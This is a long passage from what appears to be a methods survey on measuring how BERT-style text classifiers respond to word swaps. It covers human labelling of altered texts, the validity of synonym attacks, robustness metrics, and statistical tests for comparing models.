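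Their tests on pairs of questions show why the rule has to take the task into account, since replacing one person's name with another can either preserve or change the correct label. If a tester changes a name to the same new name in both questions, the answer to "are these duplicates?" should stay the same. If the name changes in only one question, the pair should not be duplicates, as when one question is about what India thinks of Donald Trump and the other is about what India thinks of John Green. BERT failed 11.8% of the time when the name changed in both questions and 35.1% when it changed in one. RoBERTa's failure rates were 9.4% and 30.1%.

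Rules of this kind check how a model's predictions relate to each other, not whether the first prediction was right. A model that misclassifies the original tweet passes the invariance test if it gives the altered tweet the same wrong label. A model that labels every pair "not duplicates" would get a perfect score on the test that changes one name. Running both kinds of test on the same model helps catch these failures, as does checking its accuracy on the original texts.

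### Semantic robustness and preset labels

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the field has been using the wrong definition of robustness. The standard definition, which comes from image recognition, requires the prediction to stay the same for every input vector within a small distance of the original. In text, almost none of those vectors correspond to a word. A tester can restrict the region to real words, but then the test covers only word-for-word substitutions, and a model that handles every substitution in "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". The region may also contain antonyms of the original word.

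Their alternative, semantic robustness, asks whether the model is still right after the edit, whatever happens to the label. It starts with a linguistic rule R, such as negation, which turns a text s into a set of altered texts. Let p be the model's performance on the task as a whole, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and let p′ be its performance on the altered texts. The model is semantically robust to R at s if

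E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where E means the average over the altered texts and τ is a small tolerance. If p is 0.90 and τ is 0.05, the model needs an average of at least 0.85. Suppose that R reverses the true label and the model keeps its old prediction. The standard definition would count that as robust, while here it lowers p′ and counts against the model.

This definition still needs true labels, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska get them from templates, which are sentences with slots and a preset label. For example, "It is false that this comedy movie is very good" comes from a template labelled negative. The words that fill the slots come from short lists chosen so that the label never changes. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested a BERT model that scored 90% on SST-2, the set of film-review sentences. On the templates, it scored 79% for negation, 70% for mixed praise and criticism, and about 85% for sarcasm.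 On sentences that other researchers had collected for the same phenomena, it scored 86% for negation, 60% for mixed praise and criticism, and 71% for sarcasm. BERT did better on sarcasm than on negation in the templates but worse in the collected sentences, so a template score is weak evidence of how well a model handles a phenomenon in general.

They also tested whether training for the standard kind of robustness helps, using small networks rather than masked language models, and found mostly no benefit. Convolutional networks improved on negation templates, from an average of 38% to 47% or 50% depending on the training setting, but with two labels that is no better than guessing.

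A preset label is consistent, but it isn't always the label a reader would give. One negation template, "This [genre] movie is not [very] [bad]", is labelled positive. Its fillers include "extremely" and "boring", so "This comedy movie is not extremely boring" counts as positive. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted either positive or neutral for a similar sentence, "The food is not poor". Some of BERT's errors on the negation templates may therefore be on sentences whose labels many readers would dispute.

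### Asking people to write and check the edits

People can also write the altered text to fit a label chosen in advance. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave crowd workers a film review with the opposite label and asked them to revise the review so that the new label applied and the text stayed coherent, without making unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. They also collected revised sentence pairs for natural language inference. Three other workers checked each of these labels, and the researchers resolved split votes. After this check, they discarded about 9% of the data.

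A BERT model trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 87.4% on original test reviews and 82.2% on the revised versions. Most of these revisions changed more than one word, so the drop is only indirect evidence about word swaps.

The edits themselves are better evidence about whether a review has a key token. Two workers revised each review, and Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions both had edited by the number either had edited. This overlap was 26% overall, 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16% for the longest reviews. People who reverse the same review therefore mostly edit different places, and a long review is less likely to have one word that decides its label.

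In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts decide whether the correct label had changed. A contrast set is a small group of texts that differ slightly from one test item, usually in a way that changes the true label. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, because they know best what the labels mean. They also recommend that the writers not look at any model's predictions as they edit, because the edits would then drift towards that model's weaknesses. In one negative review, the reviewer had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". An expert made the review positive by changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy".

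On 488 film reviews, a BERT model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of cases. To check whether the edited reviews were harder or had wrong labels, Gardner and colleagues labelled at least 100 pairs themselves, with nobody labelling their own edits. Their accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so bad labels do not explain the model's drop of nearly ten points.

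The expert edits also seem to have been harder for BERT than the crowd's. Both teams drew on the same reviews, and a BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 originals fell only from 93.2% to 88.3% on the crowd's edits. But expert editing is slow, and three people spent about 70 hours on the film reviews. Gardner and colleagues doubt that software could replace the experts, because a program that could reliably change a text's true label would usually need to be able to do the task already. They also point out that contrast sets can only reveal faults, so a model that passes may still fail on edits nobody wrote.

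### Edits by a language model, labels by people

In the more recent FLUKE, GPT-4o writes the altered texts and people check them. The prompts cover 17 kinds of change, from spelling to dialect, and several involve replacing words. A program first discards any text that GPT-4o changed too much. The rest go through two rounds of checking on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, with four annotators assigned to each text.

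In the first round, annotators saw both versions and judged whether the new one contained the intended change and read fluently. The share of texts that passed varied widely by type of change: 93% for a more casual style, 75% for replacing a word with a related one (such as a synonym or a broader term), 73% for negation, which included antonyms, and 50% for replacing a word with one that has a prefix or suffix.

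In the second round, annotators label the altered text using the task's own definition, without knowing the original label. The 53% figure for negated film reviews comes from this round. In a task where the model decides which person a pronoun refers to, swapping two names changed the correct answer in 82% of cases, and negation changed it in 49%. Otmakhova and colleagues then count a prediction as correct if it matches the new label.

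The same division of labour suits a word-swap test. Software can propose hundreds of replacements with little effort, but people who don't know what the tester expects should decide the correct label for each changed text. FLUKE also checked its annotators by including unmodified texts whose labels were already known.

### Did "synonym" attacks preserve meaning?

Attacks on classifiers mostly rely on the unchecked assumption that a synonym preserves the label. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the words that four such attacks had inserted: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. BERT-Attack and BAE both take their candidate words from BERT. The targets were BERT models fine-tuned to classify news topics and Yelp reviews. By the usual count the attacks looked powerful, with TextFooler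 succeeding on 85% of the news items and 90% of the Yelp reviews.

For each attack, the researchers showed ten people each of 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement, without any context. They showed five people each of another 100 pairs with about eleven surrounding words and the changed word highlighted. They asked this second group whether "the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment", and asked the first group a similar question about the isolated words. People answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (7), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

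People can easily misread a question about meaning. The researchers included test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "good" and "bad". In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an example and a note explaining that fitting the context was not enough.

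| Attack | Mean rating, words alone | Mean rating, in context | Swaps rated above 5, in context | Estimated share of successful attacks that preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

For every attack, raters on average disagreed that the replacement preserved the meaning, with or without context. PWWS's rating was more than a point lower when raters could see the context. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of its replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

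The last column is an estimate, because people rated single swaps and most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it has a mean rating of at least 5. Let q be the share of swaps that reach this threshold and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. Then

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

If 10% of attacks change one word, 20% change two and 70% change five, then with TextFooler's q of 0.24, the share that preserves meaning would be 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.24² + 0.7 × 0.24⁵, or about 3.6%. Nearly all of those attacks would change only one or two words. Using the real counts, the researchers concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

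Raising q to the power i treats the swaps in a text as independent, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. They argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone.

But if acceptable swaps cluster in certain texts, more attacks will consist entirely of acceptable swaps than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each text has either only acceptable swaps or none, about 24% of TextFooler attacks would be valid instead of 4%, assuming that short attacks have no better swaps than long ones. The range of 96% to 99% therefore depends on the assumption that swaps are independent. The broader finding holds even in the extreme case, where about three quarters of TextFooler's successes and 97% of BAE's would still contain at least one swap that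 people did not accept.

### Changed meaning and changed labels

Hauser and colleagues asked about meaning rather than the label, but a replacement can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. When PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a news item about a scientist's analysis, the meaning of the sentence changed but the topic of the article stayed the same. If the classifier then changed its prediction, the result was a real fickle example made with a divergent replacement. In a film review, a similar swap might remove the verdict, so a changed prediction would not necessarily be an error.

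This may partly explain why earlier evaluations were more favourable. Chen and colleagues cite the TextFooler and BERT-Attack papers, where human raters judged that the altered texts mostly kept their meaning and label. Hauser and colleagues suspect that raters who compare two long, nearly identical documents don't look closely at the few words that differ. But the original label can still be correct for a review with one odd word, so both findings could be correct.

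Many of the fickle errors in the literature on synonym attacks therefore came from words with a distant meaning. These errors are evidence about divergent replacements more than about synonyms, but they are skewed because an attack searches for the most damaging word. Its success rate doesn't show how often an ordinary divergent replacement would change a prediction. And without a new label for each altered text, nobody can tell how many of the changed predictions were wrong.

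### Texts with no agreed label

Some altered texts have no correct label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define the oracle so that it rejects any text that doesn't belong to the task, such as a mushroom risotto recipe submitted as a film review. Their rules must generate only texts that the oracle accepts. In FLUKE, annotators could answer "neutral" or "not sure", depending on the task, and the researchers dropped texts that received these answers.

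A two-label model cannot label a sentence neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to work around this with BERT and RoBERTa by treating any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as neutral. BERT still failed on 94.6% of plainly neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft," and RoBERTa on 81.8%. Counting these as ordinary mistakes would be unfair because the models' training examples were all positive or negative, but such a model usually strongly favors one label even when a sentence expresses no sentiment.

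Readers may agree that neither label applies to the "municipal" review, which leaves its label undefined. With "not extremely boring", readers may split between positive and negative, which makes the text ambiguous. Annotators need separate answers for "neither label applies" and "I can't decide" so that the tester can tell these cases apart.

Texts with an undefined label should be left out of the error counts, because no prediction on them can be correct, but the tester should still report how many there were for each type of swap. If 5% of antonym swaps and 60% of random swaps leave no correct label, the remaining random-swap texts will mostly be those in which other words still support the original label. That label is easier to predict on such texts, so comparing error rates on only the remaining texts would make random swaps look more harmless than they are.

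When readers disagree about whether some labels have changed, the obstinate rate should be reported as a range. Suppose readers check 100 antonym swaps and agree that 70 reversed the label, 10 left it unchanged and 12 left the text with no label, but disagree about the other 8. The model keeps its prediction on 20 of the 70 reversed texts, an obstinate rate of 29%. It also keeps its prediction on 3 of the 8 disputed texts. If only those 3 disputed texts had reversed labels, the rate would be 23 out of 73, or 32%. If only the other 5 did, it would be 20 out of 75, or 27%. This range is narrow, but with more disputed texts it could be too wide to rank two models.

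### Reporting annotator agreement

The share of texts on which annotators agree is easy to understand but can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two annotators each label a random 90% of reviews "positive" and the rest "negative" without reading them. They will agree on about 82% of the reviews. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. These two annotators would score about 0, and perfect agreement would score 1.

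Otmakhova and colleagues report alpha alongside a majority rate, the share of texts on which most annotators chose the same answer. For the labels of negated film reviews, alpha was 0.54 and the majority rate was 84%. They give the majority rate more weight because, they argue, alpha suits a fixed group of annotators and theirs changed from text to text. However, three people choosing between two labels always produce a majority, even if they guess, so the majority rate should be reported with a chance-corrected figure.

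Studies should report both figures separately for each type of swap, because an average over all the texts can hide that readers agree about "tedious" and disagree about "municipal". They should also report the exact question, the instructions and the available answers, since many workers in the first trial by Hauser and colleagues accepted "bad" for "good" under instructions that did not warn against it.

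## Which measures turn word swaps into a robustness score?

Once people have decided the correct label of each altered text, the tester can count the model's errors. Researchers count them in several ways. Two definitions of attack success, for example, give 93.75% and 45% for the same attack on the same BERT model.

### Flip rate and agreement

The simplest measures compare the model's two predictions and ignore the true labels. For n altered texts,

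flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ f(x)]

agreement = 1 − flip rate

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model that changes its label on 30 of 100 altered reviews has a flip rate of 30% and an agreement of 70%. Neither measure needs human labels, which makes them cheap, but neither can separate right answers from wrong ones.

For meaningless texts, Gupta and colleagues' ideal is that predictions agree with the original ones only at the level of chance, which is 50% with two labels and 33.3% with three. This baseline is too low if the original predictions are lopsided. Suppose a model calls 80 of 100 reviews positive and then answers "positive" to every meaningless version. Its agreement is 80%, although its answers no longer depend on the text. A fairer baseline is how often the original predictions would agree with predictions for randomly chosen altered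 texts, which here is also 80%.

### Accuracy against the new label

With human labels for the altered texts, the tester can calculate

accuracy on altered texts = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x′) = O(x′)]

Accuracy on the altered reviews can be higher for a model that made more mistakes on the originals. Suppose a two-label model classifies 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and a swap then reverses the true label of each review. If the model ignores the swaps and repeats all its predictions, its accuracy on the altered reviews is 20%, because the 20 predictions that were wrong are now right. A model with 95% accuracy on the originals would score only 5% if it also ignored every swap.

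The remedy is to count only texts that the model first classified correctly, as the definitions of fickle and obstinate examples require. That gives two error rates:

obstinate rate = obstinate examples / correctly classified texts whose true label changed

fickle rate = fickle examples / correctly classified texts whose true label stayed the same

Both models in the example now have an obstinate rate of 100%. But each model is scored on its own set of texts, and a weak model's set may contain only easy ones. So when comparing models, the tester should also report both rates on the texts that every model classified correctly.

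### Probability and confidence

To detect swaps that weaken a prediction without changing it, the tester can measure the change in class probability,

Δ = F(x) − F(x′)

where F is the probability that the model gives to the label it first predicted. The average of Δ can mislead because softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1. With two labels, a swap that cuts the gap between their logits from 5 to 3 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.953. A swap that moves the gap from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. The logits shifted by the same amount both times, but the second swap adds eleven times as much to the average. Reporting the change in the logit gap as well avoids this problem.

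Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the label it predicts. On meaningless text, it should ideally be 1/N, where N is the number of labels. The RoBERTa model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI had a confidence of 94.6% on such text, compared with 98.3% on the originals.

They also tried three standard methods of improving calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. The methods improved calibration on ordinary texts, but agreement on reordered text only fell from 82.4% to between 80.4% and 81.9%. One method, temperature scaling, could not have changed any label, because it divides all the logits by the same number, which leaves the highest logit highest.

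A model's high confidence after a word swap is a fault only if the altered text has no clear label. If "tedious" replaces "gripping" in a review, for example, a good model should be confident that the review is negative.

### What an attack success rate counts

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, ran TextFooler on a BERT model with 100 sentences from SST-2. The model classified 48 correctly, and the attack changed the prediction on 45 of those. They report a success rate of 45/48, or 93.75%, but another formula in the same paper divides by the whole test set, which would give 45%. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines success rate as the drop in accuracy, which in this experiment was also 45 points, from 48% to 3%.

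Dividing by the number of correctly classified texts is the better choice. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) does so to keep a model's ordinary accuracy from distorting the comparison. But the count has to appear next to the percentage. Gidatkar and colleagues call RoBERTa remarkably resilient because BERT-Attack had a 0% success rate, but that rate is based on only seven attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for zero successes in seven attempts is 0% to 41%. Their BERT result is also doubtful, because the model's 48% accuracy on a two-label task is no better than guessing, so it had probably not learned the task.

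Even with the right denominator, a tester cannot compare an attack's success rate with the flip rate from single swaps, because an attack succeeds if any of its many alterations works. If each alteration had a 5% chance of changing the label, an attack with 50 independent alterations would succeed on about 92% of texts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Alterations of the same text are not independent, so the actual success rate would usually be lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

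*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of possible alterations as (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 for a text of W words with T substitutes for each word. Ten words with five substitutes each allow about 60 million altered texts. An attack can't try them all, so its success rate also depends on how it searches.

Yoo and colleagues attacked one BERT model, fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, with ten search methods and three sources of substitutes. The success rate ranged from 29.9% for replacing words in random order with neighbours in counter-fitted vectors to 96.6% for an elaborate search through HowNet, a database of word meanings. The source of substitutes mattered more than the search method, since the same search reached only 47.2% with counter-fitted vectors.

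The robustness score also depends on how many times an attack may query the model. In *TextHacker* (2022), two older attacks on BERT did poorly with up to 2,000 queries per text but improved rapidly when allowed more.

Attacks that look for obstinate examples have the same problem. Chen and colleagues searched each MNLI text for a single antonym swap that would leave BERT's prediction unchanged, and found one for 57.5% of texts. The share of antonym swaps that BERT misses could be much lower, because the search needs only one miss per text. If each text offered four possible swaps and the model missed each with an independent probability of 20%, the search would succeed on 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of texts. To measure how often a model misses an ordinary swap, the tester has to choose the word and its replacement before seeing any predictions on the altered texts.

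### Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis

A tester can also put many replacements into the same slot and measure how much the model's score varies. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, did this with the names of well-known people. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun such as "she" in each comment with one name after another. Write f(x) here for a model's numerical score on the original comment and f(xₙ) for its score with name n. Their measures are:

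- **score sensitivity** of a name, the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments;
- **score deviation**, the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names for one comment, averaged over comments;
- **score range**, the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest for one comment, averaged over comments;
- **label distance**, the average over names of 1 − |A ∩ Aₙ| / |A ∪ Aₙ|, where A is the set of comments that receive the positive label (such as "toxic") before the swap and Aₙ is the set that receives it afterwards.

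They tested a toxicity model with scores from 0 to 1 and a sentiment model with scores from −1 to 1. The toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. In Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

Across the four sources, the score deviation was 0.022 to 0.025 for toxicity and 0.070 to 0.083 for sentiment. The score range was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. The sentiment scale is twice as wide as the toxicity scale, but the sentiment model was more sensitive even with its figures halved. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not identify the two models, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the measures than as evidence about BERT or related models.

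Score sensitivity can hide large effects because increases and decreases cancel. If a name raises the score by 0.3 in half the comments and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, its score sensitivity is zero. Score deviation would usually reveal these changes because it doesn't let them cancel. Score range can grow but never shrink as the tester tries more names, so its values from two studies are comparable only if both tried the same number of names. Two other measures, κ and ρ, cover a model's whole vocabulary.

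Label distance needs careful interpretation because it leaves out every text labeled negative both before and after a swap. Suppose a model labels 60 texts positive before a swap and 50 after it, with 45 in both groups. The two groups together contain 60 + 50 − 45 = 65 different texts, so the label distance is 1 − 45/65, or about 0.31. Fifteen texts lost the positive label and five gained it, which makes 20 flips. The flip rate would be 20% in a test of 100 texts and 2% in a test of 1,000, but the label distance would be about 0.31 in both.

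For the toxicity model, the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold score at which a comment counted as toxic. Prabhakaran and colleagues took this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of toxic labels could change. In the invented example, however, 15 of the 60 positive texts, or 25%, lost their label. The researchers also found high label distances at high thresholds, although comments with high toxicity scores tended to change less. One possible reason is that few comments pass a high threshold, so a few changed labels have a large effect on the distance.

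The method assumes that the correct score does not depend on the name. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". Exceptions would be far more common when words are replaced by others with distant meanings. These measures are therefore evidence of error only on texts where people have confirmed that the swap leaves the true label unchanged.

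### Retention and centred accuracy

A drop of 20 points in accuracy means more on a task where guessing already gives 50% than on one where it gives 33%. Retention allows for this by measuring how much of a model's advantage over chance survives the alteration:

R = 100 × (altered accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

Clean accuracy is the accuracy on the original texts. If it is 90%, accuracy on the altered texts is 70% and chance is 50%, then R = 100 × 20/40 = 50. With three labels, chance is about 33%, so the same two accuracies would give an R of about 65.

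Retention can also be negative. If swaps reverse every true label in a two-label task and the predictions of a model with 90% clean accuracy don't change, its accuracy on the altered texts is 10% and R is −100. The measure becomes unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance. For a model with 55% clean accuracy on two labels, a one-point change in accuracy on the altered texts changes R by 20.

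Altered text can also push a model towards one answer, which lowers its accuracy even if it still ranks the texts sensibly. Centred accuracy corrects for this. The tester subtracts each label's average score over all the altered texts from its score on each text, then takes the label with the highest result as the prediction.

In an invented example, two of four altered reviews are truly positive and two are truly negative. The model's scores for "positive" are 3.0, 2.6, 1.6 and 1.2, and its score for "negative" is always 1.0, so it labels all four positive and its accuracy is 50%. The average scores are 2.1 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative". Subtracting each label's average from its scores changes the positive scores to 0.9, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.9 and the negative scores to 0. The model then labels the first two reviews positive and the last two negative, and all four predictions are correct.

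Centring accuracy can change the retention score substantially. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all nouns from MNLI and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large text generator, then gave the same answer to 87% of items. Its retention was 22% by ordinary accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy.

However, centring can distort the results of a word-swap test. If a tester reverses only positive reviews, almost every altered review is truly negative, and a good model should label nearly all of them negative. Subtracting the averages would remove this pattern as if it were a bias, turning many correct predictions into errors. Centring makes sense only if the altered texts have a balanced mix of true labels.

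### A worked example

In a made-up example, a tester makes one antonym swap in each of 400 film reviews that the model had classified correctly as positive or negative. Human readers confirm that the true label changed in 300 reviews and stayed the same in the other 100. The model's prediction changes on 180 of the 300 and on 20 of the 100.

The model kept its original prediction on 120 of the 300 swaps confirmed to change the label, so its obstinate rate is 40%. If the tester assumed that every antonym reverses the label, all 200 unchanged predictions would count as misses and the rate would be 50%, even though 80 of those predictions were correct because the label had not changed.

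Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval around a proportion p from n independent items:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the square root is √(0.4 × 0.6/300), or 0.028, and the interval is about 34.5% to 45.5%. The naive rate of 50% lies outside it. Collecting more reviews would not bring the naive rate closer to the true rate, because the error comes from the assumed labels.

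The tester also makes 400 synonym swaps in correctly classified reviews. Readers confirm that none of the swaps changes the true label, and the model changes its prediction for 24 of them.

| Swap | True label | Texts | Predictions that changed | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Changed | 300 | 180 | 120 obstinate | 40% | 34.5–45.5% |
| Antonym | Unchanged | 100 | 20 | 20 fickle | 20% | 12.2–27.8% |
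| Synonym | Unchanged | 400 | 24 | 24 fickle | 6% | 3.7–8.3% |

The 40% miss rate on reversals is hard to interpret without the 6% rate of fickle errors on synonym swaps. A second model that changed its prediction on 60% of all altered texts, whatever the new word meant, would also miss 40% of the reversals, but it would make fickle errors on 60% of the synonym swaps. Unlike that model, the first responds at least partly to the change in meaning. Reporting only the synonym result would be just as misleading, since a classifier that always predicts the same label would score a perfect 0%.

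This happens with real models too. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly inserted synonyms, the success rate of synonym attacks on MNLI fell from 36.6% to 10.6%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57.5% to 63.3%.

Combining the rates into one accuracy figure would hide the difference between them. The first model is right on 260 of the 400 antonym swaps and 376 of the 400 synonym swaps, or 79.5% overall. With 100 antonym swaps and 700 synonym swaps, the same model would score 90.4% at the same error rates.

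### Several swaps in one review

The interval in the example is valid only if the 300 reviews are independent. Testers often save effort by making several swaps in each text, and a model that misses one antonym in a review is likely to miss others there. Suppose the 300 swaps came from 100 reviews, with three swaps in each, and the model always treated the three alike. The test would then contain only 100 independent observations, and the interval would widen to 30.4%–49.6%.

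Real data usually fall between these extremes. Miller's clustered standard error handles them by adding a term for how similar the results within each group are:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 if the model missed swap i and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the overall miss rate. The sum covers every ordered pair of different swaps from the same review. If results within a review are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. Miller found that the clustered standard error was more than three times the ordinary one on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage.

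Alternatively, the tester can resample the reviews. This means drawing reviews at random with replacement, keeping all the swaps from each one, recalculating the rate, and repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because the paraphrases of one question are not independent. Word-swap tests may need to resample whole word pairs for the same reason. If "good" becomes "bad" in 90 of the 300 reviews, the result depends heavily on how the model handles that one pair.

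### Comparing two models

Two models tested on the same altered texts will often misclassify the same ones. A paired test takes this overlap into account, so it can detect smaller differences than a comparison of two separate averages. Suppose a second model misses 99 of the 300 confirmed reversals (33%), compared with the first model's 120 (40%). If the results are treated as separate samples, the confidence interval for the 7-point difference runs from about −0.7 to 14.7, so the difference could be due to chance.

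Now suppose that both models missed the same 80 texts, the first alone missed 40, and the second alone missed 19. McNemar's test looks only at the texts on which one model was right and the other wrong. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which applies it to transformer classifiers, gives the formula

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. With 40 and 19, χ² is 400/59, or 6.8. If the models were equally good, a value this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The paired interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 12 points.

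The formula is an approximation that works poorly with small counts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses an exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the exact test with two methods tried on 20 problems. Eight problems are solved only by the first method and one only by the second. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either method, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 20/512, or 3.9%.

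McNemar's test can also be used to compare two swaps in one model. The tester tries a divergent replacement and its control swap separately in the same slot of each text, then counts the texts where only the divergent replacement changed the label and those where only the control swap did.

When many models or types of swap are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. Chandrahas re-examined a published ranking of nine language models and corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

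### Training the same model again

Fine-tuning is partly random because the new classification layer starts with random weights and the training examples come in random order. A number called the seed determines both. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that changing only the seed produced large differences in BERT's performance, especially on small datasets.

Two runs with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual texts. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa with five seeds per task and compared every pair of runs. On average, two runs gave the same label to 98.1% of the sentences in SST-2 and 96% of the question pairs in QQP, but to only 71.8% of the items in RTE, a small inference dataset. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites an earlier finding that changing the seed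 alters about 8% of predictions on MNLI.

All of these texts were unaltered. A single trained model normally gives the same text the same label every time, so this disagreement doesn't add random flips to a word-swap test. But a retrained model may flip on different texts and have different error rates. The interval of 34.5% to 45.5% in the worked example therefore describes one trained model, and a claim about BERT or ModernBERT in general needs several runs of each. If five runs had obstinate rates of 34%, 38%, 40%, 43% and 45%, their mean would be 40% and their standard deviation 4.3 points. A single run of another model at 36% would be weak evidence that the other model was better.

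Some fine-tuning runs fail outright. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds per dataset. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139, and one run in the study identified no positive texts correctly. A run that gives every text the same label would have a flip rate of zero on any swap, so the tester should report each run's accuracy on the original texts next to its swap results.

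## How often do models miss a swap that reverses the meaning?

BERT often keeps its label when an antonym replaces an important word, but the rate is hard to estimate. In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues found an antonym swap that left the model's label unchanged in 57.5% of the texts they attacked. However, they used a search to pick the swaps, and nobody checked the true labels of the altered texts.

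### Single-word swaps before BERT

An earlier test avoided both problems but came too early to include BERT. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) started from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs built on image captions. They made each new pair by taking a sentence from the training data and changing one word to produce the second sentence. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". Under SNLI's rules, both sentences describe the same event, so this pair is a contradiction.

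Three crowd workers checked each pair, and the researchers dropped any pair that even one worker found incorrect or ungrammatical. That left 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 were contradictions. The researchers chose the swaps without consulting any model's predictions, and every new word already appeared in SNLI's training data.

The table gives the percent accuracy of three neural networks on some of the swaps. The last column is for a simple rule that looks up how WordNet relates the old word to the new one.

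| Type of swap | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual encoder | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 70.5 |
| Antonyms from English-learning sites | 1,147 | 41.6 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 95.5 |
| Antonyms from WordNet | 706 | 55.1 | 74.6 | 67.9 | 94.5 |
| Colours | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.7 |
| Countries | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 100.0 |
| Ordinal numbers | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 40.7 |
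| All pairs in the test | 8,193 | 51.9 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 85.8 |

The networks had scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on SNLI's ordinary test, and Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the new test at 94.1%. A network that predicts entailment whenever two sentences share nearly all their words would do well on synonyms and fail on antonyms, so the high scores on synonyms probably don't mean that the networks recognised synonyms.

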